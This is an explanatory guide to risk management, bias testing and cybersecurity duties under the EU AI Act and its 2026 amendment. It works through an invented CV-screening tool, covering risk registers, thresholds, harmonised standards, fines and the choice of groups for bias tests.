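# Risk management and repeated testing for bias, unequal treatment and security under the EU AI Act

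## What the Act requires, of whom and from when

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions start to apply in stages. It regulates uses of AI according to the risk they pose. It bans nine practices (including social scoring), puts detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, requires some transparency about chatbots and synthetic media, and leaves most other AI software alone. Companies that make general-purpose models, such as large language models, have separate duties. In July 2026 the EU amended many of the Act's articles through a second regulation, which postponed the high-risk rules by twelve to sixteen months. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital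 Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces that regulation's official text.

### Systems, models and the people responsible for them

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and developers can build it into many products, but it needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system.

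Most duties fall on the provider. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. The deployer is the organisation or person using a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. The Act also covers foreign providers that sell into the EU, and foreign providers and deployers if people in the EU use the system's output.

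Suppose a company sells a recruitment tool that reads CVs, scores them and shortlists the highest-scoring applicants. The company is the provider, and an employer that fills vacancies with the tool is a deployer. If the company built the tool on a language model licensed from an AI laboratory, the laboratory is the provider of the model, but the company is still responsible for the tool as a whole. Article 25 requires them to agree in writing what information and technical access the laboratory will supply.

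An employer becomes a provider if it puts its own brand on the tool. It also becomes one if it uses a general chatbot that was not sold for recruitment to rank applicants, because this gives the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose. Under the 2026 amendment, the original maker must then give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

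### Two routes to high-risk status

Annex I of the Act lists EU product-safety laws, including those on medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to carry out an assessment. Under the amendment, a component that only assists users or improves convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendment also removed machinery from the main group, and the Commission is to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules instead.

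Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what the provider intends it to do, so the same software can be high-risk when intended for hiring but unregulated when intended for recommending films.

The CV tool is high-risk under Annex III, which covers systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The European Commission gives CV-sorting software as its example for the employment category. Article 6 exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task, and a program that merely converted CVs into a common format might qualify. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which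 means automatically evaluating personal aspects of an individual, so it clearly excludes a tool that scores applicants on their CVs.

The Act applies the label "high-risk" to systems, so a general-purpose model is never high-risk in this legal sense. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the companies that build on them and keep a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models have further duties because of "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to such models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

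### The duties in outline

| Article | Duty | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Run a risk management process throughout the system's life | Provider of a high-risk system |
| 10 | Control the quality of training, validation and test data, and examine the data for bias | Provider of a high-risk system |
| 15 | Achieve and keep an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Provider of a high-risk system |
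| 17 | Keep a quality management system: written policies, procedures and responsibilities | Provider of a high-risk system |
| 26 | Follow the instructions for use, assign competent human oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs | Deployer of a high-risk system |
| 27 | Assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use | Certain deployers, chiefly public bodies and private providers of public services |
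| 72 | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release | Provider of a high-risk system |
| 73 | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Provider of a high-risk system |
| 55 | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk |

Article 27 requires only some deployers to do the impact assessment. A city council that recruits with the CV tool must do one, but an ordinary private employer need not. Banks that score credit and insurers that price life or health cover must also do one for those uses.

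A national market surveillance authority normally supervises the high-risk duties. Under the amendment, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, instead supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If an AI laboratory sold its own CV tool, it would report serious incidents to the AI Office.

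### Risk, bias and vulnerability

Under Article 3, a risk depends on both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The article gives no formula for combining the two and no scale for either. The method the provider chooses, and has to defend, can therefore determine whether a rare but grave harm rates as equal to a common but mild one.

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For a recruitment tool, a breach of fundamental rights is the most likely of these, because unlawful discrimination can amount to one.

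The Act requires providers to look for biases and vulnerabilities but defines neither term. Article 10 refers to biases likely to affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. In practice, "bias" means a systematic difference in how a system's data or outputs treat groups of people, and that difference may be lawful. "Discrimination" is the narrower legal term for unequal treatment that the law forbids. The Act uses "vulnerability" of people, such as children, in its ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, and of systems in Article 15, where it means a weakness that someone can exploit to change the system's behaviour or extract information from it.

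### When the rules start

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delayed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, just before the requirements for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August. According to its recitals, the requirements were delayed because the technical standards, national authorities and assessment bodies were late, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. The requirements now apply from fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the CV tool, and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

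The Act applies to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. A recital equates such a change with a "substantial modification", the Act's term for an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. So if the invented company releases its tool in 2026 and never significantly changes it, the high-risk rules may never apply to it. A vendor that keeps rebuilding its product will probably lose the exemption before long. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes significantly.

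The rules for general-purpose models, including Article 55, started to apply earlier, and the amendment did not change their dates. Providers of new models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reporting, have formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III and these two articles are in Chapter IX. The law firm White & Case also notes, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), that the deferral does not extend beyond Chapter III. Yet the two articles almost certainly have no practical effect at present. Both concern high-risk systems, and a system becomes high-risk only through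 Article 6, whose classification rules are among those postponed. The rule on existing systems supports this reading, since it exempts them from the whole Act, not only Chapter III, until they change significantly. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to issue its guidance and template for the monitoring plan. The amending articles do not state that Articles 72 and 73 have no effect yet, so this is an inference from how the law fits together. A provider that wants a working monitoring system by December 2027 will still have to build it before then.

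Employers that use a CV tool must already comply with data protection law and the rules against discrimination in hiring, which were not postponed. The amendment also brought forward one permission in the Act, so providers can already, under strict conditions, process special-category data such as ethnic origin or health to detect and correct bias.

### Who checks compliance

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's technical requirements. There are two main procedures. In the first, called internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process, with no outsider involved. In the second, the checks are done by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority.

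Article 43 requires internal control for seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment. The CV company therefore assesses itself, signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. For biometrics, the eighth area, a provider may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications that the Commission has adopted. Until those exist, a notified body must assess the system. Annex I systems follow the procedure in their own product law, which often involves an outside body. A substantial modification to an Annex III or Annex I system requires a new assessment.

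Self-assessment makes the provider's records especially important. No official has to see the CV tool's bias tests before employers start using it, and an authority that asks questions two years later will rely largely on what the company recorded at the time.

### Harmonised standards and how far they have got

The Act's requirements are broad, and harmonised standards are meant to give engineers something more specific to work from. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications, and recognised European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request. For the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC do most of this work through a joint committee called JTC 21. Once the Official Journal cites a standard, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers, so an authority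 that disagrees has to show why. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that complies in another way has to demonstrate its compliance itself.

Of the four standards that matter most for risk management and testing, only EN 18286, on quality management, is finished. CEN and CENELEC announced it in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) as the first standard published in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives 12 July 2026 as the date of its adoption and 14 October as the date it takes effect as a harmonised standard, after citation in the Official Journal. Following EN 18286 helps a provider with Article 17, but it creates no presumption that the provider has managed risk properly, dealt with bias or secured the system.

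The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is still a draft. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, gives 7 May 2026 as the start of the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote, and 30 March 2027 as the forecast publication date. Germany's standards body, DIN, took public comments on the draft until 11 November (*AI Risk Management*, 2026). The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the levels, so even the finished standard may not specify how large a gap between groups the CV company can accept.

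The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, entered its enquiry on the same day in May, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date. The bias standard, prEN 18283, appears to be further behind. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet from July 2026, lists it as under development, along with the other two, and the German edition of the draft, in DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), dates only from November.

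These forecasts deserve some caution because, by the catalogue's dates, the risk management draft reached its enquiry almost fifteen months late and the cybersecurity draft more than eight. To make up time, CEN and CENELEC have decided that a draft that passes its enquiry can skip the final formal vote, and the committee then deals with the comments in the next version (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A first edition may therefore go out with known objections unanswered. Citation took about three months for EN 18286, and at that pace the risk management standard would gain legal effect around the end of June 2027, five months before the CV company has to comply.

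### Fines

Article 99 sets the maximum fines, and member states set the detailed penalties within these limits. Using or selling a prohibited system can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for breaching the main duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 9, 10, 15, 17 and 26, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. The higher of the two figures normally applies, so for the high-risk duties the percentage determines the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises the lower figure applies, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €300,000 for breaching a high-risk duty. The amendment extended this relief to somewhat larger companies, called small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices.

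The list of duties that carry the 3% fine omits Articles 27, 72 and 73, so national law sets the penalties for breaching them. Article 17, which is on the list, narrows this gap because it obliges providers to have procedures for monitoring and incident reporting. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can fine a breach of any applicable provision and add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day that a company fails to comply with its orders. For general-purpose models, the Commission can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

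## Setting up the risk management process

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to set up a risk management system, document it and keep it running throughout the AI system's life. This is a "continuous iterative process", so the provider repeats the steps whenever a new version, a complaint or a test result changes what it knows about the risks. The steps below follow the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 9*.

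### From identifying risks to choosing measures

The provider begins by identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use it as intended. A CV tool is unlikely to injure anyone, so its risk register will mostly cover risks to rights, above all the right not to suffer discrimination. Fines, lost customers and bad publicity do not belong in the register. The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, expressly excludes risks to the organisation itself, according to iTeh Standards.

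Next, the provider estimates how likely and severe each harm is, both in intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Such misuse is use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Under the draft standard, it can be deliberate or accidental. For example, an employer might run the CVs of its existing staff through the recruitment tool to decide whom to make redundant.

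The provider must also evaluate risks that post-market monitoring reveals. No monitoring data exist before the first release, so this step only becomes useful when the provider repeats the process.

The last step is to adopt measures to address the risks. The safer reading is that these must cover the risks of misuse as well as those of intended use. Article 9(2)(d) refers only to the risks identified in intended use, but Article 9(5) requires the reduction of risks "identified and evaluated" under the whole of paragraph 2, which also requires providers to estimate the risks of misuse.

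During this process, the provider must consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. The CV company would have to consider 16-year-olds applying for apprenticeships. The draft standard treats people who depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood as potentially vulnerable, and it mentions job loss as a temporary cause of vulnerability, so many ordinary applicants could qualify. Companies that already run a risk process under other EU laws, such as medical device makers, may add these steps to it.

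### Risks the provider can leave out

Article 9(3) limits the risk management process to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. If an employer advertises only in places where few women will see the vacancy, no change to the CV tool will make more women apply. That risk falls outside Article 9, although the employer must still obey discrimination law.

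The limit leaves many risks in scope, because a provider can reduce them at least a little by warning the customer. One such risk is that recruiters accept the ranking without reading any CVs. The recruiters work for the customer, but this risk is in scope because the provider designs the screen they look at and writes their instructions.

Read literally, Article 9(3) would also exclude from the process a grave risk that no redesign or warning could reduce, so nobody would have to judge whether that risk was acceptable. This is hard to reconcile with Article 9(5), which requires the overall residual risk of the system to be acceptable. A careful provider therefore records each risk it has excluded, with the reason, and considers it when deciding whether to release the system.

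### The order of measures

Article 9(5) requires the provider to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, the provider must also add mitigation and control measures for risks it cannot eliminate. Finally, it must give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training.

The wording of Article 9 suggests an order of priority among risk management measures. Design must go as far as is technically feasible, and controls are for risks that design could not eliminate. This would mean that a provider cannot choose a warning over a feasible redesign. VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association, maintains instead that Article 9 sets no priority and that the order comes from standards such as 18228. The draft standard explicitly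 puts safe design first, protective measures second, and information and training last.

Suppose the CV tool's scoring model gives lower scores to applicants with career breaks, which women take more often than men. Retraining the model without that feature is a design measure. Sending borderline rejections to a human reviewer is a control, and a line in the manual about career breaks is information. The line in the manual is the weakest of the three because it works only if a busy recruiter remembers it. Article 9(5) requires the provider to consider what knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, so instructions that only a statistician could follow would be a weak measure.

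Measures can also interfere with one another. Article 9(4) requires the provider to consider the combined effect of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A detailed explanation of every score helps recruiters spot mistakes, but if it leaks, applicants can use it to game the tool. A filter that strips hidden text from CVs may garble files with unusual layouts, including some made with assistive software, and so lower the scores of disabled applicants. After fixing one risk, the provider should therefore test again for the others.

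Once the measures are in place, the residual risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The overall risk needs its own assessment because hazards compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tool wrongly leaves out 10 of every 100 qualified applicants. If recruiters reinstate 80% of those, 2 are lost, but if they reinstate only 20%, 8 are lost. A provider that assesses the tool's error rate and the recruiters' habits separately could find each tolerable and overlook the combined loss of 8. VDE notes that the provider may not put the system on the market if the overall residual risk is unacceptable.

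### Thresholds before tests

Testing helps the provider find the right risk management measures and check that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's requirements. The provider tests the system as appropriate during development, and in any event before release. Some tests may take place in real-world conditions, under the safeguards in Article 60.

Article 9(8) requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The metric is the quantity measured, and the threshold is the value that separates a pass from a fail. Fixing both in advance stops the provider from deciding that a result is good enough after seeing it. To prove convincingly that the threshold was set in advance, the provider needs a record of it dated before the test.

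The Act does not explain "probabilistic". A sensible reading is that the threshold should take account of chance, since a test covers only a sample of cases. Suppose the CV company wants to be 95% confident that hidden text gets an applicant onto the shortlist less than 1% of the time. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent trials would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. So the company can test 300 CVs containing hidden text and require that none succeeds. Ten trials without a success would show, with the same confidence, only that the rate is below about 26%. Even 300 trials support the claim only for the kinds of hidden text in the sample, and a real attacker will look for others.

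### Who does the work

Article 17 makes the risk management system part of the provider's quality management system, which is where the provider assigns each risk an owner, a deadline and a budget. The provider must write down its procedures for testing before, during and after development, including how often it tests, and set out the responsibilities of management and other staff.

Article 17 does not prescribe job titles, but the rules for general-purpose models offer a useful example. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. That code does not bind the CV company, but the company can divide responsibility in a similar way. A manager who can delay a release would own the risk, somebody else would help to track it, a person outside the product team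 would check the work, and the board would oversee them all. In a firm of ten people, one person will hold more than one of these roles, but the owner of a risk should not be the only one to check it.

Following ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, may not be enough to meet the Act's requirements. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) explains that ISO/IEC 42001, unlike EN 18286, is not meant to become a harmonised standard under the Act.

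The draft of 18228 specifies much that Article 9 leaves open. It calls for a risk management policy, a plan, competent staff and a file that holds all the records, including a written test plan. It has separate procedures for setting the criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. It also distinguishes between hazards, hazardous situations and harms, which risk registers often conflate. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a model that marks down applicants for career breaks. A hazardous situation arises when somebody is exposed to the hazard, for instance when a woman who took two years off applies for a job, and the harm is what she suffers as a result.

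The draft defines harm to include any interference with a fundamental right, even one that causes no material loss. Under that definition, a woman is harmed if the tool scores her lower because of her sex, even if she would not have got the job anyway. A register that counts only lost jobs would leave out this kind of harm.

### A risk register for the CV tool

The register below is invented, including every rating and number. Likelihood means the chance that the harm occurs while an employer fills one vacancy, before any measures. Both ratings can be low, medium, high or very high.

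| | Qualified women missed | Hidden text alters a score | Ranking followed without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Qualified women lose the chance of an interview, possibly through unlawful discrimination | An applicant gains a place with text that recruiters cannot see, and an honest applicant loses one | Nobody corrects the tool's mistakes, so qualified people are rejected |
| Likelihood | High | Medium | Very high |
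| Severity | High | Medium | High |
| Measure | Retrain the model without career breaks as a feature | Score only the text that a human reader can see | Hide the ranking until the recruiter has recorded a view on a sample of CVs; then train recruiters |
| Test | Compare the shares of qualified women and qualified men that the tool shortlists | Score 300 CVs with and without hidden text | Place 200 strong CVs too low in practice rankings and count how many recruiters rescue |
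| Tolerance | Gap of no more than 5 percentage points | No CV gains a place on the shortlist | Recruiters rescue at least 80% |
| Owner | Head of data science | Head of security | Product manager |
| Review trigger | New model version, new type of job, or a complaint of discrimination | New file format, change to the CV reader, or a reported attack | Change to the screen, or logs showing that recruiters almost never depart from the ranking |

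The first risk has high severity partly because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected and so have little chance to object. Its test needs a defensible definition of "qualified" and enough people in each group. The 5-point tolerance also needs a justification, and industry practice would be a poor one if the industry has never measured the gap.

The third line shows how a register should change over time. Suppose that in March the company relied on training alone, and the test failed because recruiters rescued only 55% of the misplaced CVs. In May the company redesigned the screen to hide the ranking at first, and in June recruiters rescued 84%. The register should keep all three entries because they show that training was not enough and that a design change worked. The company can use this evidence if a customer later asks for the old screen back.

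### Can harm to rights be scored?

The usual way to rate a risk is to multiply its likelihood by its severity, which gives a result that is easy to sort and compare with last year's. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) gives this formula and shows it as a grid with four levels on each side. The EDPS wrote the document for EU institutions under data protection law, not as guidance on the AI Act.

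Yet the grid does not follow the formula. If each scale runs from 1 to 4, an unlikely but very significant harm and a very likely but very limited one both score 4. The grid rates the first "very high" and the second "medium". Whoever designed it evidently thought that severity should count for more, as most people would, but multiplying the two scores gives them equal weight.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) examines each part of the Act's definition of risk and finds every one ambiguous. Probability, for example, depends on how the event is defined. Suppose a fault in the CV tool has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly rejecting any given applicant. If 50,000 people apply in a year, the chance that it wrongly rejects at least one is over 99%. A provider can honestly report either figure, so the register above states its unit.

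Missing data also allow a provider to understate risk. If it equates probability with observed frequency, it can put the risk of a harm it has never seen at zero, which gives it an incentive not to look for that harm. Gasiola and colleagues recommend estimating risk under several interpretations of probability. A provider can also report the highest rate of harm compatible with its data. In the hidden-text example, that rate is high because the test was small.

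Severity is even harder to measure, because many rights have no natural unit. An EU court has awarded €400 for one unlawful transfer of personal data, but freedom of expression has no comparable price. The paper therefore ranks harms without pricing them, because it is possible to judge one interference worse than another without saying how many times worse.

When it comes to combining the two, the simplest method is expected risk, the sum over all possible harms of probability times severity:

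Expected risk = Σ *P*(*E*) × *s*(*E*)

Here *P*(*E*) is the probability of harm *E* and *s*(*E*) its severity. A catastrophic harm can count for almost nothing if its probability is small enough. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which one rates severity and then considers probability for the harms that are serious enough. They point out that the Act bans some practices largely because of how grave the interference is. Their evidence comes mainly from the rules that sort systems into risk levels, so it supports severity-first ratings inside an Article 9 register only by analogy. The approach may also exclude a mild harm to a very large number of people unless severity takes account of how many are affected.

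*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method from the European Commission's research department for researchers applying for EU funding. People sometimes call it the Commission's method, but the note states that it is not official EU guidance. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the assessor rates each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, based on the likelihood and gravity of the harm, the number of people exposed to it and the difficulty of undoing the harm. The method does not use numerical scores or average the ratings across rights.

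The ban on averaging matters more than the choice between words and numbers. If a CV tool's risk is rated "very high" for non-discrimination and "low" for four other rights, scoring these as 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 gives an average of 1.6, between low and medium. Yet applicants who face discrimination gain nothing from the tool's low risk to freedom of religion. Separate ratings have two drawbacks: assessors cannot rank whole systems by a single figure, and they may disagree about where "high" begins.

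The most defensible risk register uses numbers for frequencies and error rates and ordered categories for severity, and does not multiply one by the other. Some legal scholars object to measuring rights because a right is a limit on what others may do, not a quantity to trade. Their objection is a good reason not to offset one right against another. But it hardly justifies not counting how often a tool passes over qualified women, since without that count nobody can tell whether a risk management measure has worked.

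### The deployer's own assessment

Article 27 requires a city council that recruits with the CV tool to assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment describes how and for how long the council will use the tool, who is likely to be affected, what specific risks they face, how humans will oversee the tool, and what the council will do if those risks materialise, including how people can complain.

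The council should build on the provider's work but cannot simply copy it. The provider may have shown that trained recruiters recover 84% of misplaced CVs in a practice exercise, but only the council knows whether its one personnel officer will have time to read any of the 900 applications for a popular post.

The deployer must send the results of the fundamental rights impact assessment to the market surveillance authority on a template from the AI Office, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*. Where a data protection impact assessment already meets some of the requirements, the fundamental rights impact assessment complements it. The Commission published a draft of the template on 16 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the questions follow the structure of Article 27(1),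 and an explanatory notice covers who must do the assessment, when, and how it relates to the provider's duties. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office is recruiting deployers to try the draft on one of their systems. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it, and an online version will be available.

A standard form makes assessments easier to compare, but it can also encourage people to fill them in without thinking. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls the temptation to reduce the assessment to a checklist "inherently dangerous". ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, recommends that assessors have expertise in fundamental rights, or get help from someone who has it, and that they involve stakeholders throughout.

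Such experts are scarce. In an interview with APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, Mantelero said that data protection officers were the best candidates, given the right training. The training matters because, according to Mantelero's note, data protection assessments do little to address other rights in practice. The authority has also released a free program that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). Such software can organise an assessment, but people still have to investigate what happens to the applicants.

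### Should providers judge their own risks?

Article 9(5) requires that residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who decides. The CV tool needs no outside assessment before sale, so the company that wants to sell it makes this judgement. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", where companies choose whichever measurement method gives the most convenient result. The draft standard leaves companies this freedom because it lets the provider set the acceptable levels.

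Outsiders also cannot easily follow how that standard is being developed. ETUC's newsletter notes that ongoing standards projects are confidential. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in the development of AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

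The best argument for letting the provider judge first whether a risk is acceptable is that its judgement is not final. The provider has to fix its thresholds before testing and keep the evidence, so an authority can later check the decision against the provider's own criteria. The draft standard defines acceptable risk by "the current values of society", which gives the authority a basis for rejecting criteria that merely suit the provider. Courts apply discrimination law regardless of what the provider has written in its risk register. An outside assessor would also depend heavily on the provider's tests, because the provider knows the system best.

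This answers part of the objection. Fixing thresholds in advance prevents a company from loosening them later, but it can still choose lenient ones at the start. If the CV company had set its tolerance at 20 percentage points, it could have passed its own test with a tool that shortlists 60% of qualified men and 40% of qualified women. An authority could challenge that figure, but only after the tool had been in use, and only if it asked. The reply therefore depends on how often authorities inspect registers, and there is no record of that yet because the duties have not begun to apply. In the meantime, a provider can make its judgement more credible by recording why it chose each tolerance, consulting people who represent applicants before it decides, and giving someone outside the product team the power to refuse approval.

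### How to recognise a paper exercise

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer et al., 2026) breaks Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act down into 87 separate requirements, which four raters classified. Only a minority directly addressed sources of risk specific to AI, and most concerned processes or documents. A provider could satisfy many of them and still know little about how its system behaves.

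*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) distinguishes controls, such as policies and sign-offs, which show that an organisation has assigned and recorded the work, from tests, which show what the system does. A file needs both, because even a risk management process that exists only on paper usually has plenty of controls.

The clearest sign of a neglected process is a risk register with no dated changes. A CV tool that has been through six model versions will have behaved unexpectedly at some point, so if its register is unchanged since release, probably nobody has opened it since. The dates should also show that the tolerance was set before the test and that the test was run before the release. If the tolerance is 7 points and the measured gap is 6.9, it is worth checking whether the tolerance was set after the test.

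Other signs are in the content. If every measure is a warning or a training course, the provider has probably not looked for a design fix. If no test has ever failed, the tests may be too easy. Entries such as "bias may occur" would fit any product and suggest that somebody copied them from a template. If a risk's owner cannot delay a release, that person lacks the authority to manage the risk.

None of this is conclusive, since a company can invent dates and a simple system may change little. Records from the software that stores the code and test results are harder to fake than a spreadsheet. An inspector with an hour could pick one line of the register, ask for the raw results behind it, and ask the person responsible for that line what changed in response.

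## Choosing groups and obtaining data for a bias test

The CV company's risk register sets a limit on the gap between qualified women and qualified men. Before the company can test whether it meets that limit, or run a similar test for other groups, it must decide which groups to compare and find out who belongs to them. Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for the data, and Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendment, allows some use of special-category data to look for bias.

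### What Article 10 requires of the data

Article 10 covers three kinds of data. A model learns from training data, developers use validation data to adjust it and choose between versions, and they hold back testing data for an independent evaluation before release. The provider must manage all three in a way that suits the system's intended purpose. Among other things, it has to consider where the data came from, how staff cleaned and labelled them, and what it assumes the data measure.

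Assumptions about what the data measure matter a great deal for a CV tool. If the company labels past applicants "good" when an employer hired them, it assumes that employers hired the right people, and the model will learn any prejudice those employers had. Van Bekkum (2025), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, cites a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped, which had been trained on ten years of CVs, mostly from men.

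Article 10(2)(f) requires the provider to examine the data for biases likely to cause harm or unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This happens if the tool favours men, employers hire more men as a result, and the company trains the next version on those hires. Point (g) requires appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. Neither point specifies which groups to examine or how large a bias has to be before the provider must correct it.

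The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Several data sets can meet these requirements together even if none does alone. The data should represent the people on whom customers will use the system, who may differ from the general population, and must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. For example, a tool trained on Greek CVs may misjudge Dutch qualifications. Van Bekkum doubts that one system can handle hiring in several countries without adjustment for each, so a company that sells across the EU should at least test its system separately for each national market.

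### Which groups to test

Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is a good starting point for choosing which groups to test. It prohibits discrimination on an open-ended list of grounds that includes sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, race, colour, ethnic and social origin, language, religion, opinions, membership of a national minority, genetic features, property and birth. EU anti-discrimination directives cover six characteristics: sex, age, disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. A recruitment tool's provider should have a good reason for leaving any of these six out of the test.

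The company can then narrow the list by asking how its tool could pick up each characteristic. First names usually reveal sex, and graduation dates reveal approximate age. Surnames, languages and foreign degrees hint at ethnic origin, and a career break or an unusual layout may reflect a disability. Few CVs contain anything about genetic features, so the company can leave those out and record why. It may also need to add groups to suit the context. If the tool scores writing style, for instance, the company should compare native speakers with other applicants.

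Some biases appear only in people with a particular combination of two characteristics. In the invented example below, half of the qualified applicants are women, and a tenth of each sex is 55 or older. The figures are the shares of applicants that the tool shortlists.

| Qualified applicants | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 55 | 82% | 78% | 80% |
| 55 and over | 62% | 98% | 80% |
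| All ages | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Tests by sex and by age each find no gap, yet the tool shortlists only 62% of qualified older women. If the company never compares older women with other applicants, it will release the tool believing that it treats both women and older people fairly. A later correction that helps one group may also harm another that the company isn't measuring.

Testing every combination of characteristics is impractical. Six characteristics with only two values each produce 64 combinations, many of which will contain very few people. Extra comparisons also raise the chance of a false alarm. If the company makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64% even when the tool treats everybody alike. It is better to choose a few combinations in advance, each for a stated reason. Older women belong on the list because the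 tool might mark them down both for career breaks and for early graduation dates.

### Why some tests need sensitive data

Sex and age are ordinary personal data, so the company can test for bias against older women under the normal data protection rules. Disability, religion or belief, ethnic origin and sexual orientation are special-category data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing such data unless an exception applies.

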